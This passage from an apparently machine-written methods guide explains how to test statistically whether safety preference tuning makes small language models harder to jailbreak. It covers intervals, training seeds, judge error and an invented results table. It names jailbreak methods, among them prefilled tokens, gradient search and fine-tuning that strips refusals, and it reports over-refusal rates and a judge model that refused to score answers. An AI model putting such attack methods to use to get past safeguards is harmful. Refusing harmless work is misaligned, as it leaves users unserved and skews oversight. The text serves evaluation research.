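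*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) is a free Python library that runs paired tests, computes clustered standard errors and corrects for multiple comparisons, using a table with one row per item. In a reanalysis of nine models ranked on MMLU, three of the eight gaps between adjacent models weren't significant after correction for the 36 possible pairs.

### When nothing seems to change

A p-value above 0.05 isn't evidence that tuning had no effect. The first Danube model's direct ASR was almost the same before and after DPO, but the confidence interval includes a rise of 15 points. To claim that an effect is negligible, the laboratory has to decide beforehand what range counts as negligible, then show that the whole interval lies inside it. If that range is 5 points either way and a fifth of the results change after tuning, the laboratory needs at least about 300 requests, even if the measured difference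 is zero.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* takes such limits from an earlier method by Kaplan, which also had two checks that a jailbreak study could easily copy. The first compares two sets of answers from the same model, so any difference must be noise. The second includes a change with a known effect, to confirm that the test can detect one. For the second check, a jailbreak study could add a cautious system prompt to the untouched checkpoint, if a pilot has shown that the prompt makes the model refuse more. If the test finds a difference in the first check or misses the one in the second, its result for the safety arm means little.

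### Several training seeds

None of these intervals accounts for randomness in training. Another seed might have produced a safer or less safe model from the same pairs, so the laboratory should train each arm at least three times with different seeds.

Across Chang and colleagues' 150 models, the safety-training seed accounted for 19% of the variation between models, the pretraining run for 32% and the pretraining data for 49%. A single model's average was typically 3.44 points away from the average for its pretraining data. Together, these figures imply a standard deviation of roughly 2 points due to the safety-training seed. Two arms with one seed each could therefore differ by up to about 6 points by chance alone. With three seeds each, this falls to about 3.5 points.

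Rerunning only the DPO step may produce less variation than this. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026), three DPO runs on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, labelled as using different orderings of the training data, had refusal rates within 1 point of one another. Results can vary more with other kinds of training, as in the 9-point spread between seeds that Fraser and colleagues found.

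Suppose three seeds give ASRs of 28%, 31% and 34% in the safety arm (mean 31%) and 36%, 40% and 41% in the imitation arm (mean 39%). A t-test, which accounts for the small number of runs, gives a 95% interval of about 2 to 14 points for the 8-point difference. This is convincing evidence that DPO did better, but only on these requests. The laboratory can resample seeds and requests together to account for chance variation in both.

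*DACE* (2026) applies a simpler rule to an adversarial training method for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which is above the small range. It compares the difference between two methods with the larger of their standard deviations across three seeds. The main safety differences were 10 to 100 times as large as the variation between seeds. The two methods scored so closely on answering harmless prompts and following instructions that the paper treats their ranking as noise.

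All the arms start from one SFT checkpoint, so adding seeds doesn't show whether the result applies to another model. In the Arabic study, DPO lowered the Qwen model's refusal rate from 92.8% to 86.1% on harmful prompts and from 22.6% to 17.9% on harmless ones, but it raised a Llama model's refusal rate on both. The laboratory should repeat at least the untouched, helpfulness and safety arms on a second model family before it makes a general claim.

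### What to report

The table below uses invented numbers to show which results readers need to judge a claim. The figures for trained arms are averages over three seeds. All figures are percentages except those in the second-to-last row, which are changes in percentage points.

| | Untouched | Imitation | Helpfulness | Safety | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, direct request, 1 try | 20 | 8 | 31 | 5 | 11 |
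| ASR, held-out templates, 10 tries | 55 | 43 | 64 | 33 | 45 |
| ASR, rewriting attack, 10 tries | 70 | 63 | 78 | 54 | 65 |
| ASR, gradient search, 500 steps | 60 | 57 | 66 | 52 | 58 |
| ASR, ten prefilled tokens, 1 try | 62 | 58 | 65 | 55 | 60 |
| Harmless prompts not properly answered | 6 | 11 | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 52 | 50 | 56 | 51 | 55 |
| Harmful answers that the judge missed | 10 | 12 | 9 | 15 | 12 |
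| Other answers that the judge flagged | 8 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Held-out templates: change from untouched (95% interval) | – | −12 (−20 to −4) | +9 (+1 to +17) | −22 (−30 to −14) | −10 (−18 to −2) |
| Held-out templates: lowest and highest seed | – | 40–46 | 61–67 | 30–36 | 42–48 |

Each attack needs its own row because Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues found that ASR varied widely between attack styles. The laboratory should also calculate an interval for any other comparison it bases a claim on, such as the one between the safety and imitation arms.

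Measuring over-refusal can reveal an effect that ASR misses. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) reports on a model trained to refuse harmful requests in Hausa. After SFT on its smaller dataset, the model wrongly refused 40.5% of harmless prompts. After DPO, it refused 11.0% of them and still refused every harmful prompt, so a test using only harmful prompts would have shown no benefit from DPO.

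Judge error should be reported separately for each arm, even though all the arms derive from the same model. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* compared two common judges on more than 5 million answers. The gap between the judges' attack success rates varied by up to 24% among four models built from the same Mistral 7B. The paper suggests checking at least 100 answers by hand for any new defence. Judge error can also be large overall. In Chang and colleagues' study, the judge put the average non-refusal rate at 52.8%, and a check against human labels lowered it to 27.8%.

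The report should also state how many answers the judge scored. The Manacá developers found that their judge, a language model, had refused to score any answer to two of the six safety questions in one test. Their software had silently left those questions out of the average in every earlier report.

### Which results would support each view

The invented results support the view that safety preference tuning makes a model harder to jailbreak. In the safety arm, ASR falls by 22 points on held-out templates and over-refusal rises by only 3 points, while in the helpfulness arm ASR rises. If the imitation arm had done as well as the safety arm, the safe answers would explain the drop, rather than the preferences. Equal ASRs in the safety and untouched arms under every attack, with narrow intervals, would count against the view.

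The prefilling row fits the surface-refusal view. Tuning cuts the success of direct requests by three-quarters, but it lowers ASR by only 7 points when the attacker writes the first ten tokens of the answer. A small improvement under the gradient search would also fit this view. The view would be weaker if ASR fell about as much with prefilling as it did for direct requests. If the imitation arm resisted prefilling better than the safety arm, that would support the more specific complaint about the DPO loss.

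Comparing the untouched arm with the helpfulness arm tests whether ordinary preference tuning makes small models easier to jailbreak. In the table, ASR on held-out templates is 9 points higher in the helpfulness arm, and the interval excludes zero. ASR on direct requests is 11 points higher, which suggests weaker refusals, since better instruction following would mainly help the more elaborate attacks. If both arms had the same ASR on two model families, with narrow intervals, that would be good evidence against this effect.

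The figures in the table cannot test the claim that prompt attacks are the wrong test for open weights. To test it, the laboratory would have to give the untouched and safety arms the same further fine-tuning and then measure ASR again. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, a Llama 3.1 model tuned with DPO on safety pairs went from an ASR of 0% to 67% after training on 100 harmless examples. If the two arms were equally easy to misuse after the further fine-tuning, the safety stage would have offered protection only while the model was left unmodified. If the safety arm still had a clearly lower ASR, even after deliberate attempts to remove its refusals, that would be evidence that preference tuning can protect open weights too.
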